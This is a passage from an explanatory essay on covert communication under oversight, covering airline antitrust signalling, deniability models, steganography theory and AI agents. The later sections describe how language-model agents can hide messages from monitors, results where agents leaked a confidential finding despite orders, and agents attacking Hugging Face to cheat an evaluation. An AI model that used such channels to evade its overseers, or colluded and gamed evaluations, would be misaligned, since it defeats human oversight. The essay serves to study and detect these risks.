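Both cases concerned Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, which forbids agreements between competitors. An airline may cut its seats on its own, even if it expects others to follow. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explained in Lincoln Daily News when the inquiry began that only an agreement to cut seats is illegal, and that proving one can be extremely difficult without messages that state it explicitly.

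Courts therefore look for parallel behaviour together with *plus factors*, facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. One example is a cut that would lose money unless rivals joined in, and another would be internal emails about how a rival would react to a speech. In the capacity case, Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, a law firm for the passengers, says the judge found enough evidence of both parallel behaviour and plus factors. Public statements can contribute to such a case, but a court must still be able to infer that the companies reached an understanding.

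An invitation that nobody accepts falls outside Section 1, because there is no agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can still challenge one under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over an earnings call. On the call, the chief executive said Valassis would raise its prices and stop pursuing the customers of its one main rival, News America, if News America left Valassis's customers alone. He warned that the price war would otherwise resume. The commission alleged that investors did not need that much detail. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

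Anderson's remark about discipline contained no such terms. Alaska's 2008 statement came closer, because its management said it would make some cuts, see what competitors did, and reverse the cuts if it was losing ground. But an investor would want to know that too, since an airline that cuts seats while its rivals don't may lose money.

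## A committee that decides in full view of an observer

In *Subversive Conversations*, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025) study a conversation between two people with the same aims. They talk in plain language, and an overseer sees every message, understands it as well as they do, and learns what they decided. Investigators who read the airlines' earnings calls, by contrast, had to guess what "capacity discipline" meant to a rival. The overseer objects if the decision was probably against his interests, but the two can still often do exactly what they would have done in private.

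Each committee member knows half of the relevant facts and chooses how much to say aloud and in what order. The members need no code or shared secret.

### Nine possible mines

In the main example, a company is deciding whether to open a mine. One manager knows the economic benefit and another knows the environmental cost. The benefit and the cost are independent, and each is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, so there are nine equally likely projects.

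| | Cost 0 | Cost 1/2 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 0 | Mediocre | Bad | Bad |
| Benefit 1/2 | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
| Benefit 1 | Good | Good | Mediocre |

The managers want to open both good and mediocre mines. The public, which is the overseer here, cares more about the environment and wants only the good ones. It will accept a mine that is at least 50% likely to be good.

The benefits manager speaks first and says only whether the benefit is 1/2. If it is, the cost manager can decide. She rejects the mine if the cost is 1, which would make it bad, and accepts it if the cost is 0 or 1/2, without saying which. When she accepts, the public knows that the mine is equally likely to be good (cost 0) or mediocre (cost 1/2).

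If the benefit isn't 1/2, it must be 0 or 1. The cost manager accepts at once if the cost is 0, since such a mine can't be bad. The mine is then mediocre if the benefit is 0 and good if the benefit is 1, so the odds are again even. If the cost is higher than 0, the cost manager says so and leaves the decision to the benefits manager, who rejects the mine if the benefit is 0 and accepts it if the benefit is 1. A mine accepted this way is good if the cost is 1/2 and mediocre if the cost is 1.

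The managers have now accepted all six mines they wanted and rejected the three bad ones. Each acceptance leaves the public with one good mine and one mediocre mine to choose between, so it never has grounds to object. Neither manager would gain by departing from the plan, because it always gives them the decision they want.

Suppose instead that the benefits manager states the benefit. If it is 1, the managers accept the mine whatever the cost, and the public puts the chance that the mine is good at two in three. If it is 1/2, the odds are even, as before. But if it is 0, the managers want only the mine with no cost, and accepting it reveals that it is mediocre. The cost manager could state her figure first, but then the mine with a cost and a benefit of 1 would be exposed.

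Plain speaking fails because it makes some acceptances look better than they need to. The managers want three good mines and three mediocre ones, so if one acceptance looks more likely to be good than mediocre, another has to look more likely to be mediocre. The roundabout conversation avoids this by pairing each mediocre mine with a good one.

### Deniability and slack

Antic and colleagues divide the possible facts into three zones. In the agreement zone *A*, everyone wants to accept. In the rejection zone *R*, everyone wants to reject. In the conflict zone *C*, the committee wants to accept and the overseer doesn't. The *deniability constraint* says that after any conversation *h* that ends in acceptance,

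P(*A* | *h*) ≥ P(*C* | *h*).

This deniability is stricter than the kind that protects someone offering a veiled bribe, because the innocent explanation must be at least as likely as the guilty one. This resembles the balance-of-probabilities standard in American civil cases. The committee doesn't need to defend its rejections, because it rejects only what the overseer would also reject.

*Slack* is P(*A*) − P(*C*) before anyone speaks. To get its way, the committee needs this difference to be zero or more after every possible conversation. Slack is the average of those later differences, so it can't be negative either. In the mining example, it is zero.

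The same reasoning applies at every step of the conversation. If the committee can satisfy an overseer who reads the transcript later, it can also satisfy one who listens live, and even one with the formal power to make the decision.

If one manager knew both the benefit and the cost, enough slack would be sufficient, because she could say "accept" and nothing else. Two managers have to talk to find out what they want, and in doing so they may reveal too much.

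### When talking leads nowhere

Suppose a drug company has run two trials, and a different manager knows the result of each. The company wants to sell the drug if at least one trial worked, but the regulator wants it sold only if both did. If each trial independently had a 90% chance of working, there is an 81% chance that both worked and the two sides agree on selling, an 18% chance that only one worked and they disagree, and a 1% chance that both failed. Because agreement is much more likely than conflict, a single manager who knew both results would have no difficulty getting the outcome the company wants.

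The two managers can't do this, because to drop the drug when both trials have failed, they have to learn that both failed. Just before they do, one failure must be public while the other result is still unknown. If the other trial worked, the company will want to sell, but the regulator will know that only one trial succeeded. Raising the chance of success to 99% wouldn't help, because this situation could still arise.

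When there is no slack, the managers can't even begin. Suppose each trial has a 2/3 chance of working, so that agreement and conflict each have a probability of 4/9. If the first manager announced a success and sold the drug, the regulator would be content, since the other trial probably worked too, but the remaining cases would contain more conflict than agreement. The first manager can safely say only things that leave the regulator's estimate of her trial at 2/3, and the other manager learns nothing from them either.

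Antic and colleagues call this a *dead end*, meaning that no acceptable conversation lets the committee reach its preferred decision. They prove that when each player has a finite number of possible signals, every dead end breaks down into copies of three simple ones. The drug company with 2/3 odds is an example of the first. In the second, the company would still sell after a single success, but the regulator cares about only one of the trials. In the third, the regulator wants two successes and the company wants the two results to match, whether good or bad.

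They also give an exact test for whether a suitable conversation exists. The test tracks two of the overseer's beliefs, one about each player's information. A statement by one player changes only the belief about that player, and it can't change that belief on average, because if one possible statement would raise it, another would lower it. The committee can get its way if some series of such changes leads from the starting beliefs to final beliefs that satisfy the deniability constraint in every case. In the drug example, any series that can end with two known failures can also end with one failure and one success, which the regulator won't accept.

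### Where the committee always gets its way

A committee choosing between two options that look equally good beforehand never reaches a dead end, however much it favours one of them. Suppose two job candidates, Alice and Bob, each deserve a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. One member of the hiring committee knows Alice's score and the other knows Bob's. An overseer wants the committee to hire the better candidate, but both members prefer Alice unless Bob is more than 30 points ahead.

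The member who interviewed Alice first names two scores that are equally far from the middle, one of which is hers. Say they are 20 and 80. If Bob's score lies between them, the other member states it. If Bob's score is 40, they hire Alice. She is either 40 points better than Bob or 20 points worse, and the overseer can't tell which.

If Bob's score lies outside that range, the second member says only that it does. The first member then gives Alice's exact score, and the second decides. If Alice scored 80, they hire her regardless of Bob's score. His score is equally likely to be below 20 or above 80, so the odds that they hired the higher scorer are again even.

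The same conversation works whatever the size of the committee's bias, because the size of the bias affects only the final decision. The conversation takes four rounds, including the decision, and Antic and colleagues prove that no conversation with fewer rounds works for every size of bias.

They prove similar results for three other situations:

- The committee favours the option that is more likely to be better.
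- Nobody outside the committee knows which option it favours, so long as a stronger case for one option never makes the committee less willing to choose it.
- The committee is neutral but the overseer is sceptical. If benefit and cost can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the overseer wants the benefit to exceed the cost by some margin, the committee succeeds for any margin up to about 0.29. Beyond that, slack is negative and success is impossible.

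Antic and colleagues conclude that the power to subpoena a hiring committee's messages is unlikely to eliminate bias on its own. They add that activists under surveillance could use the same freedom.

All this assumes that the two players' facts are unrelated, so neither player understands the other's words better than the overseer does. If the facts were related, one player could say something that the other could interpret better than the overseer could. Antic and colleagues note that this would in effect let the players encrypt their conversation.

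### A remark that is uninformative by itself

*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) studies a sender who does have such an advantage. Suppose a share price is equally likely to rise or fall each week, and a newspaper's forecast is right 70% of the time, whether the price rises or falls. The company's chief executive, who knows what will happen, opens her weekly update with a remark about the weather if the forecast is right and about sport if it is wrong.

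She talks about the weather in 70% of weeks, whether the price is about to rise or fall, so nobody can infer the price's direction from the remark alone. Cheng and colleagues call this property *secrecy*, meaning that the remark is statistically independent of the fact it helps to convey. But a trader who knows the convention can work out the direction by combining the remark with the newspaper's forecast. If the newspaper predicts a rise and the chief executive talks about sport, the price will fall.

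An overseer can read both the newspaper and the update, and lacks only the shared secret, which is the rule that connects them. In *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025) consider the opposite arrangement. Their eavesdropper may know the rule but can't see the receiver's side information, as if only the trader had the newspaper.

They prove that a public message can reveal everything to the receiver and nothing to the eavesdropper exactly when the probabilities of each possible piece of side information, added up across all states of the world, total at most 1. A forecast of a rise has a probability of 0.7 before a rise and 0.3 before a fall, which add up to exactly 1, and the same is true of a forecast of a fall. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key, is a special case in which the condition requires at least as many possible keys as messages.

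A more optimistic newspaper would fail the test. If it predicted a rise before 90% of rises and 40% of falls, the total would be 1.3. Cheng and colleagues show that, with two states, the sender can then at best limit the uncertainty to the 0.3 by which the total exceeds 1. The trader would know in 70% of weeks whether the price was going to rise or fall, and would again face even odds in the other 30%.

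### A trade that needs an excuse

Even if the remark is perfectly secret, the trader's actions may expose her. If she sells her shares after the newspaper has predicted a rise, an overseer will wonder what she knows.

Cheng and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call *plausible deniability*. The receiver must act in a way that a reasonable person could have acted on the public information alone. The overseer doesn't know exactly how cautious the trader is, only that she would hold her shares without news and that better prospects make her keener to buy. If the forecast is good, she can buy, or hold and say she wasn't convinced. She can't sell, because nobody who would have held without news would sell on good news.

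The chief executive has to change her convention accordingly. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is equivalent to one that is certain to be right in 40% of weeks and no better than a coin toss in the other 60%, since 40% plus half of 60% is 70%. The chief executive can talk about the weather in the weeks when the forecast is certain and about sport in the others. The trader then follows the forecast when she hears about the weather, holds when she hears about sport, and never trades against the news.

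The table shows what this restriction costs her if a correct trade earns $100, a wrong one loses $200 and holding earns nothing.

| What the trader uses | Weeks in which she knows what the price will do | Average profit per week |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0% | $10 |
| Forecast and secret remark | 100% | $100 |
| Forecast and secret remark, with deniable trades | 40% | $40 |

It follows from one of Cheng and colleagues' theorems that no other convention could do better here while meeting both requirements.

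Cheng and colleagues call public news *directional* if its probability only rises, or only falls, as the true state improves. With more than two states, the most informative deniable messages after directional news reveal at most whether the state is above or below some cutoff. Their numerical example has three kinds of news and three states, which can be read as poor, fair and strong prospects.

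| Public news | What the receiver can learn from the news and the message together |
|---|---|
| Bad | Nothing, or that prospects are not strong, or that they are poor |
| Mixed | Whether prospects are poor, fair or strong |
| Good | Nothing, or that prospects are not poor, or that they are strong |

After bad news, the message can offset some or all of the news's effect on the receiver. But it can't make prospects look better than they did before the news, because she would have no excuse for acting on that. Mixed news gives her the most cover. In the example, such news is most likely when prospects are fair, so it makes both a disaster and a boom less likely. An investor who mainly feared a disaster could reasonably buy after hearing it, and one who mainly hoped for a boom could reasonably sell. News unrelated to the state gives no cover, so the only deniable action is the one she would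 have taken anyway.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news about it became public. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, she said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. That would have been a good excuse in the model's sense, because it explained the sale by a price anyone could see. The commission objected that the agreement was made up.

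The same mathematics can protect people who deserve it, such as whistleblowers. A compliance officer who gets a tip can act on it without revealing that anyone spoke up if the information already on file would justify the same action.

### What an overseer could change

An overseer might start by demanding stronger proof. In the mining example, the public could object unless a mine had at least a 60% chance of being good. Half of the mines the managers want are mediocre, so they would have to give up at least one of the three mediocre ones. This is an inference from the example, since Antic and colleagues say their method can handle other standards of proof but don't work out the results. A stricter standard also has a drawback, because the public would sometimes block a mine with a 55% chance of being good, even though it would rather have that mine.

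In Cheng and colleagues' model, the overseer accepts any excuse that fits some reasonable level of caution. An overseer who knew the trader's habits could presumably reject more excuses. If she had bought on every good forecast for years, a sudden decision to hold would look odd. Cheng and colleagues don't prove this, but they say that tighter assumptions about the receiver's preferences would require a more detailed test of which actions she can justify.

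Access to the private facts would help more. Whenever the managers accept a mine, one of them knows whether it is good or mediocre and keeps quiet. If the public could inspect the cost manager's files afterwards, and the managers hadn't expected this, the files would expose two of the three mediocre mines, those with costs of 1/2 and 1. If the managers had expected it, the cost manager could state her figure at the start and let the benefits manager decide, and the files would expose only the mine with a cost of 1. An inspection therefore reveals more if the committee can't plan for it. This too is an inference, since Antic and colleagues assume that the overseer never sees the private facts.

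They also assume that the observer has no control over the rules of the conversation, although their results suggest why this would matter. Their proof that some conversations need four rounds implies that a shorter limit would stop a committee from using one plan for every size of bias. In the mining example, allowing only one statement before the decision would stop the managers from getting everything they want, because the manager who decides would need to know the other's exact figure, and stating it would expose a mediocre mine. Such a limit could also prevent an honest committee from sharing what it knows.

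In *Selected Facts*, Antić and Chakraborty (2024) prove a result about rules for a related case. A single sender must support his recommendation with a fact he can prove, and he commits in advance to how he will choose that fact. Suppose a politician wants a bill passed whatever its effects, and can prove how it affects any one of three towns. Each town is equally likely to gain or lose, and the overseer wants the bill only if at least two of them gain.

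If the politician chooses which town the overseer hears about, he can get the bill passed every time. For example, he can point to the first town's gain both when all three towns gain and when only the first does, and he can pair the other outcomes in the same way. The overseer therefore always faces even odds, approves every bill and is wrong half the time. If the overseer insists on hearing about the first town, the politician can no longer form all of those pairs, and the overseer makes the right decision in six of the eight outcomes.

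Antić and Chakraborty prove that fixing the subject in advance is the overseer's best rule when every combination of facts is possible and the sender can prove any of them. Otherwise, another rule can be better. In one of their examples, where some combinations never occur, fixing the subject lets the sender win approval in three of the five cases in which the overseer would object. A rule that leaves the sender some choice reduces that to two.

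Neither paper proves that this applies to the mining company. The managers don't have to back up what they say, so ordering them to state their figures would achieve little unless somebody could check the figures.

An overseer can also look at many decisions together. Cheng and colleagues point out that an overseer who sees enough messages may work out the convention if the sender and receiver keep using the same one, but that the two could agree in advance to keep changing it. Changing the convention wouldn't hide the trader's results. Each of her trades follows the newspaper, which is right 70% of the time, yet she never loses, so like the fishing captain's brother she would soon look too lucky. That inference goes beyond the paper, which requires an excuse for each action but not for the whole record.

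## The prisoners' problem: hidden text that matches ordinary text

A careful reader might wonder why the chief executive's updates so often begin with sport, even if her opening remark doesn't reveal where the share price is going. She would be safer if nobody could tell that she was using a code. Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides its content and usually leaves it obvious that there is a message.

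Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, turned this into a mathematical problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden's men carry their letters, and the warden allows only letters that he can read and that look innocent. He allows these because he hopes to forge one that a prisoner will take for genuine. The prisoners expect this and insist on a way to authenticate what they receive.

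Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), trace the scientific study of hidden messages to this story. In their version the warden, who is the overseer, mostly just reads the messages. He puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he detects a code, so he can win without decoding anything.

### How different coded letters look

The warden can judge a letter only by whether innocent prisoners write letters like it. The *cover distribution* makes this precise by giving the probability of every possible innocent message. Perhaps half of the prison's letters mention the weather, 3% ask for money and almost none discuss the height of the wall. Coded letters have their own distribution, and the closer it is to the cover distribution, the harder the coded letters are to detect.

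In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the mismatch by *relative entropy*, which Quanta Magazine likens to an abstract kind of distance. If *C*(*x*) is the probability that an innocent letter reads *x*, and *S*(*x*) is the probability that a coded one does, the relative entropy is

*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) ln [*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters. The ratio *C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*) is above 1 for a letter that innocent prisoners write more often than plotters, and below 1 for a letter that plotters write more often. Taking the logarithm makes the first kind count as positive evidence of innocence and the second as negative. It also means that the warden can add up the evidence from several letters. The factor *C*(*x*) in front averages over the letters that innocent prisoners write, so *D* is the average evidence of innocence in an innocent letter.

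Suppose 60% of coded letters mention the weather, compared with 50% of innocent ones, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. A mention contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.091 and its absence contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.112. The total is about 0.02 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Cachin called a scheme ε-secure if *D* is less than ε. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) explains that a scheme is *perfectly* secure if coded messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, which makes *D* zero.

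### What the warden can learn from one letter

Relative entropy matters to the warden because it limits how well any test can work. Suppose he draws up a list of letters that he will treat as coded. His false-alarm rate is *C*(list), the share of innocent letters on the list, and his miss rate is 1 − *S*(list), the share of coded letters that aren't on it. The two add up to

1 − [*S*(list) − *C*(list)].

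He makes the bracket as large as possible by listing exactly those letters that plotters write more often than innocent prisoners do. Its value is then the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, or TV. Whatever list he chooses, therefore,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

A warden who ignores the letters and tosses a coin gets a sum of 1, so the most he can gain by reading them is the total variation distance (TV).

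TV can never exceed √(*D*/2), a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. With a relative entropy of 0.02, TV is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.9. If the warden is willing to flag only 5% of innocent letters, he will miss at least 85% of the coded ones. In the weather example, the best he can do is flag every letter that mentions the weather, which flags 60% of coded letters and 50% of innocent ones.

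This warden knows both distributions exactly and can compute anything he likes. A real one would do worse.

### What he can learn from many letters

If the letters are independent, their relative entropies add up. Over 25 letters the total is 0.5, so TV is at most √0.25 = 0.5 and the errors must sum to at least 0.5. Over 100 letters the total is 2, so the limit on TV is 1 and the errors must sum to at least 0, which is true of any test. We therefore can't tell from the bound whether the warden can catch the plotters over 100 letters.

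In the weather example, the overseer can detect hidden messaging by counting the letters that mention the weather and flagging correspondents who have too many. The last two columns of the table show how well this works.

| Letters read | Total relative entropy | Errors must sum to at least | Innocent correspondents flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 50% | 40% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 27% |
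| 100 | 2 | 0 | 14% | 18% |
| 400 | 8 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

Even after 400 letters, most of the prisoners the warden flagged would be innocent if only 1 in 1,000 were plotting. He also has to know to count remarks about the weather. If he checked hundreds of topics, many innocent prisoners would look unusual on at least one by chance.

If the relative entropy is exactly zero, the total stays at zero however many letters the warden reads, and he can't do better than tossing a coin. But the whole correspondence has to match, as Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. Suppose innocent prisoners mention the weather at random in half of their letters, and a plotter also mentions it in half of hers, but always in both letters of a consecutive pair or in neither. Each of her letters is ordinary on its own, but the warden can catch her by looking at them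 in pairs.

A sender who can't match the cover distribution exactly has to hide less in each letter as the warden reads more letters. For small shifts, the relative entropy grows with the square of the shift. If the plotter raises the share of letters that mention the weather from 50% by an amount δ, each letter adds about 2δ². To keep the total at 0.02 over *n* letters, she needs δ = 0.1/√*n*. That allows one extra mention of the weather in 100 letters and ten in 10,000. The amount that an imperfect sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the traffic (the *square-root law*), so the share of her letters that she can use shrinks towards zero.

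The law doesn't apply when the match is perfect. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that a sender who exactly matches the distribution of innocent messages can hide an amount of information proportional to the traffic, at least when those messages are independent of each other and she shares a secret key with the receiver. Even a small error in matching therefore greatly reduces how much she can hide in the long run.

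### Senders who can't be caught

Three results show that a sender can, in principle, leave the warden with nothing to find. Each assumes something different.

Hopper and colleagues call a scheme secure if a warden with limited computing power can't distinguish coded messages from innocent ones noticeably better than by guessing, even if he first studies many innocent messages and chooses what the sender hides. They proved that such schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.

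The prisoners must also share a secret key, and their ordinary messages must be unpredictable enough that no possible next passage has a probability of 1/2 or more. Their method would therefore fail in a prison that allowed only form letters. The sender also needs a perfect source of innocent messages to sample from, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their work. A person can't write a letter as though she had never written the one before, and the researchers expect a real warden to take advantage of this.

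Some of their schemes also survive a warden who alters messages, as the wartime censors did, so long as he makes only limited changes.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result, which holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. They showed how to achieve perfect security and which perfectly secure schemes carry the most hidden information. But the sender must know the cover distribution, and she and the receiver must agree on a private key beforehand.

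Perfect steganography assumes that the exact probability of every ordinary message is known. Nobody knows this for a person's letters, or for photographs, whose statistics depend on what was in front of the camera. But a language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so a program with access to those probabilities knows the distribution of the model's text exactly. The assumption that once made perfect steganography look like a curiosity is therefore fairly realistic for AI systems.

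Text with a hidden message can match a model's usual output and still look suspicious, because the warden compares it with what an innocent system would have written in the same situation. If he knows that a scheduling assistant normally confirms a meeting in one line, three fluent paragraphs will stand out even if they are typical of the model in general.

The warden could keep the two parties from ever meeting privately to share a key, but they may still be able to exchange hidden messages. According to Pandey and colleagues, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) constructed covert conversations that no feasible computation can distinguish from honest ones, even if the auditor knows the private information each agent was given. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, adds that results of this kind don't need a secret key agreed in advance if the conversation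 is unpredictable enough. A web browser and a site it has never contacted can likewise set up a secret key while anyone on the network listens.

Their result still rests on cryptographic assumptions and concerns an auditor who only listens. The two agents must also follow compatible procedures, which is a kind of agreement even without a shared key.

### Testing the limits on real messages

Pandey and colleagues tested both kinds of sender, one that nearly matches the cover distribution and one that matches it as exactly as possible. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a record of an incident and wrote a short message. A receiver used the message to work out which of 16 destinations the incident should go to. The record also contained a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the destination, which the covert senders passed on too.

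Neither sender visibly hurt performance on the task. The imperfect sender conveyed the fact in all 8,192 test rounds and routed 98.6% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. The other sender conveyed the fact in 97.7% of rounds and was as accurate as the honest sender.

The researchers then gave the messages to several monitors. The table shows each monitor's *AUC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen coded item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

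| Monitor | Nearly matching sender | Closely matching sender |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the structure of one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Looks at the characters in one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Looks at how surprising one message is | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the imperfect sender's method, reads one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the imperfect sender's method, reads 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
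| Knows the private fact and the code, reads 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three monitors had no information about the method and could not distinguish coded messages from innocent ones. For the nearly matching sender, the researchers estimated a total variation distance of 0.189, so on a single message any monitor's false-alarm and miss rates must sum to at least 0.81. Over batches of 16 messages, the monitor that was given the method did much better, flagging 56% of the coded batches and fewer than 2% of the innocent ones, though there were only 64 batches of each. That advantage almost disappeared when the sender matched ordinary text more closely.

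The nearly matching sender was detectable because honest messages already depended on the private fact. The researchers had told the honest model to leave out administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages still contained at least one. Pandey and colleagues prove that the covert sender's effect on the messages is proportional to how much honest messages depend on the fact, provided that the fact is equally likely to be true or false and the sender works in a balanced way. If a company trains its agents to be discreet, their honest messages depend less on private facts, so a disloyal agent is harder to detect.

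### A warden with more than the text

The last row of the table shows that extra information can solve the warden's problem. A monitor that knew the code and the private fact behind each message caught both senders every time. The fisheries inspector had a similar advantage because he could compare the brother's trips with where the fish turned out to be.

Most monitors of AI systems don't have this. Pandey and colleagues consider an assistant on someone's phone that has access to medical records and sends requests to an agent in the cloud. A monitor between them sees every request, but giving it the medical records would disclose the information it is there to protect. In their model, watching how the cloud agent carries out its task doesn't help either, because its actions depend only on messages the monitor has already read.

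Even with access to the records, an overseer can fail to detect hidden messages. If the sender and receiver share a fresh piece of secret key for each message, the messages may have no detectable connection to the private fact, even for someone who has both the messages and the fact. But a receiver who acted on the fact might give himself away by being right too often. Anwar and colleagues rely on this when they compare how different readers act on a message instead of examining the message itself.

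They object to the older approach because a real overseer may not know the cover distribution. To learn what innocent AI reasoning looks like, he would have to collect examples and check that none contained a code, but he needs those examples to detect codes. He can't borrow examples from another model, because Anwar and colleagues point out that normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. The theorems assume a warden who knows the cover distribution, so this problem adds to the limits they prove.

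Simmons's warden could also write letters himself. Similarly, an overseer could pose as one of two AI agents and see whether the other replies in code. This can expose a channel that reading the agents' messages would not reveal. Schroeder de Witt points out that the test stops working once the agents can authenticate their messages, as Simmons's prisoners demanded. Authentication is also an ordinary security measure, so an operator who adopts it to keep out impostors loses a way of checking on its own agents.

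### What language models can do

None of the theorems shows that a language model could hide messages this well by itself. A model that only writes text, without running a program, has no obvious way to calculate the probabilities that exact matching requires. Researchers have tested several weaker abilities, and the results depend heavily on what help the model gets.

The most reassuring result comes from *NEST* (February 2026), which tested whether models can work through one problem while writing an innocent-looking answer to another. It tested 34 models on five datasets and recorded whether each one refused, whether it got past a monitor and whether it solved the hidden problem. The best models managed only the simplest kinds of hiding, in toy counting tasks. *NEST* concludes that developers don't yet need to monitor AI agents for steganography, but finds that the ability is improving.

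That conclusion seems too broad, because the test was hard. The model had to solve the hidden problem and disguise its work at the same time. An agent that already knows a fact and wants to tell another agent "yes" or "no" has much less to do.

Training can give models some of the ability they lack. *StegoBench* (2026) tried to teach models 18 known methods of hiding information in text by training them on worked examples. This succeeded for methods that a model could carry out through small, local choices of words. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied the more worrying possibility that models might learn to hide messages without being taught. Anwar and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that this can happen when developers train a model against an overseer. If the overseer penalises messages that look like collusion, the training rewards a model both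 for not colluding and for colluding in ways the overseer misses.

Access to tools matters even more. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents able to run code and look things up could build working systems of the kind the theorems describe, but that two agents with no prior contact seldom settled on exactly the same one. An overseer who also sees the code the agents run might notice them building such a system, but would miss it from their messages alone.

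Agents that interact repeatedly may not need to agree on anything in advance. *Despite Instructions* (September 2026) reported experiments in which agents started with no code and received no further training. They wrote each other updates about security incidents, under orders not to disclose a confidential finding, while a monitor read every message. Several pairs learned to pass the finding on anyway, through the updates their work required. A receiver with experience of the sender picked up information that it missed without that experience.

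Getting past one monitor is much easier than passing Cachin's test, and these agents may have left statistical traces that a better monitor would find. But their shared secret was what the receiver had learned from earlier exchanges. An overseer can't prevent two agents from developing that kind of secret by withholding keys, though it could replace one of them with a newcomer and see whether the work changes.

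## Comparing a reader who may know the code with one who does not

An overseer who replaces one of two agents with a newcomer tests the readers of a message instead of its text. Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They give a message to a model that may know a code and to an outsider, a model of similar ability that doesn't know it, and compare how much the message helps each with a task. They call the difference the *steganographic gap*. Because the gap doesn't depend on how the message looks, it can reveal hidden content even in text that matches ordinary text perfectly.

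The method was developed mainly for a model that writes to itself, where the sender and the intended receiver are the same, but it also works for two separate agents. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble. A model that could reason in a secret code would still benefit from thinking a problem through, but its overseer would no longer see what it was thinking.

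### Why odd wording is weak evidence

Researchers who lack a sample of innocent AI reasoning for comparison have often asked another language model whether a model's reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This method works only if coded reasoning looks odd and innocent reasoning doesn't.

Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 whose wording is so unusual that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at coded language. Training may have rewarded these words simply because they appeared in reasoning that led to right answers.

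Groups of agents also develop odd wording. Emergence, an AI company in New York, runs simulated towns where agents live together for days or weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) explains that most tests of AI agents last only minutes or hours, so they miss behaviour that takes longer to develop. In September 2026 the company reported that its agents had begun to talk strangely. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes one of them: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time."

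Some of the press took this for a code, including Euronews in *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). But Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, explains that agents in one town had started calling independent reviewers "cold hands". The paper had presumably gone through three reviews and improved each time. In another town, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. Agents used that phrase more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

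Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so, and Baronchelli notes that the report doesn't show them deliberately hiding anything. Emergence ran each town only once, so its results don't show how reliably such slang develops. Downes says slang was less common when agents built on different models shared a town.

A much larger study suggests that new names are common. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) tracked names in more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents in every setting coined many names, but few became shared. The names that spread through a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, separate groups settled on different conventions, so an overseer who had learned one group's conventions might have to learn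 the next group's from scratch.

One town tried to write outside its simulation, and a burst of new names followed. An overseer could therefore treat a sudden increase in new names as a reason to check what a group is doing, even if each name turns out to be innocent.

Agents can also do harm using words that anyone can read. Baronchelli describes agents in OpenAI evaluations that found a shared message board and organised their work there with terms such as "HOLD", "STOP" and "owner". One of their projects was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the hope of cheating an evaluation. A monitor that looked for strange vocabulary would probably not have flagged these terms, because they are ordinary words.

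### Usable information

A reader who knows no French can't use a French document, however many facts it contains. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure the information in a message by what a particular reader can do with it. The overseer picks a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as accuracy. If *U* is the best average score a reader can reach, the *usable information* in the message for that reader is

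*I* = *U*(with the message) − *U*(without it).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the outsider's:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(outsider).

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the outsider's from 50% to 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the outsider 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the *normalised* gap,

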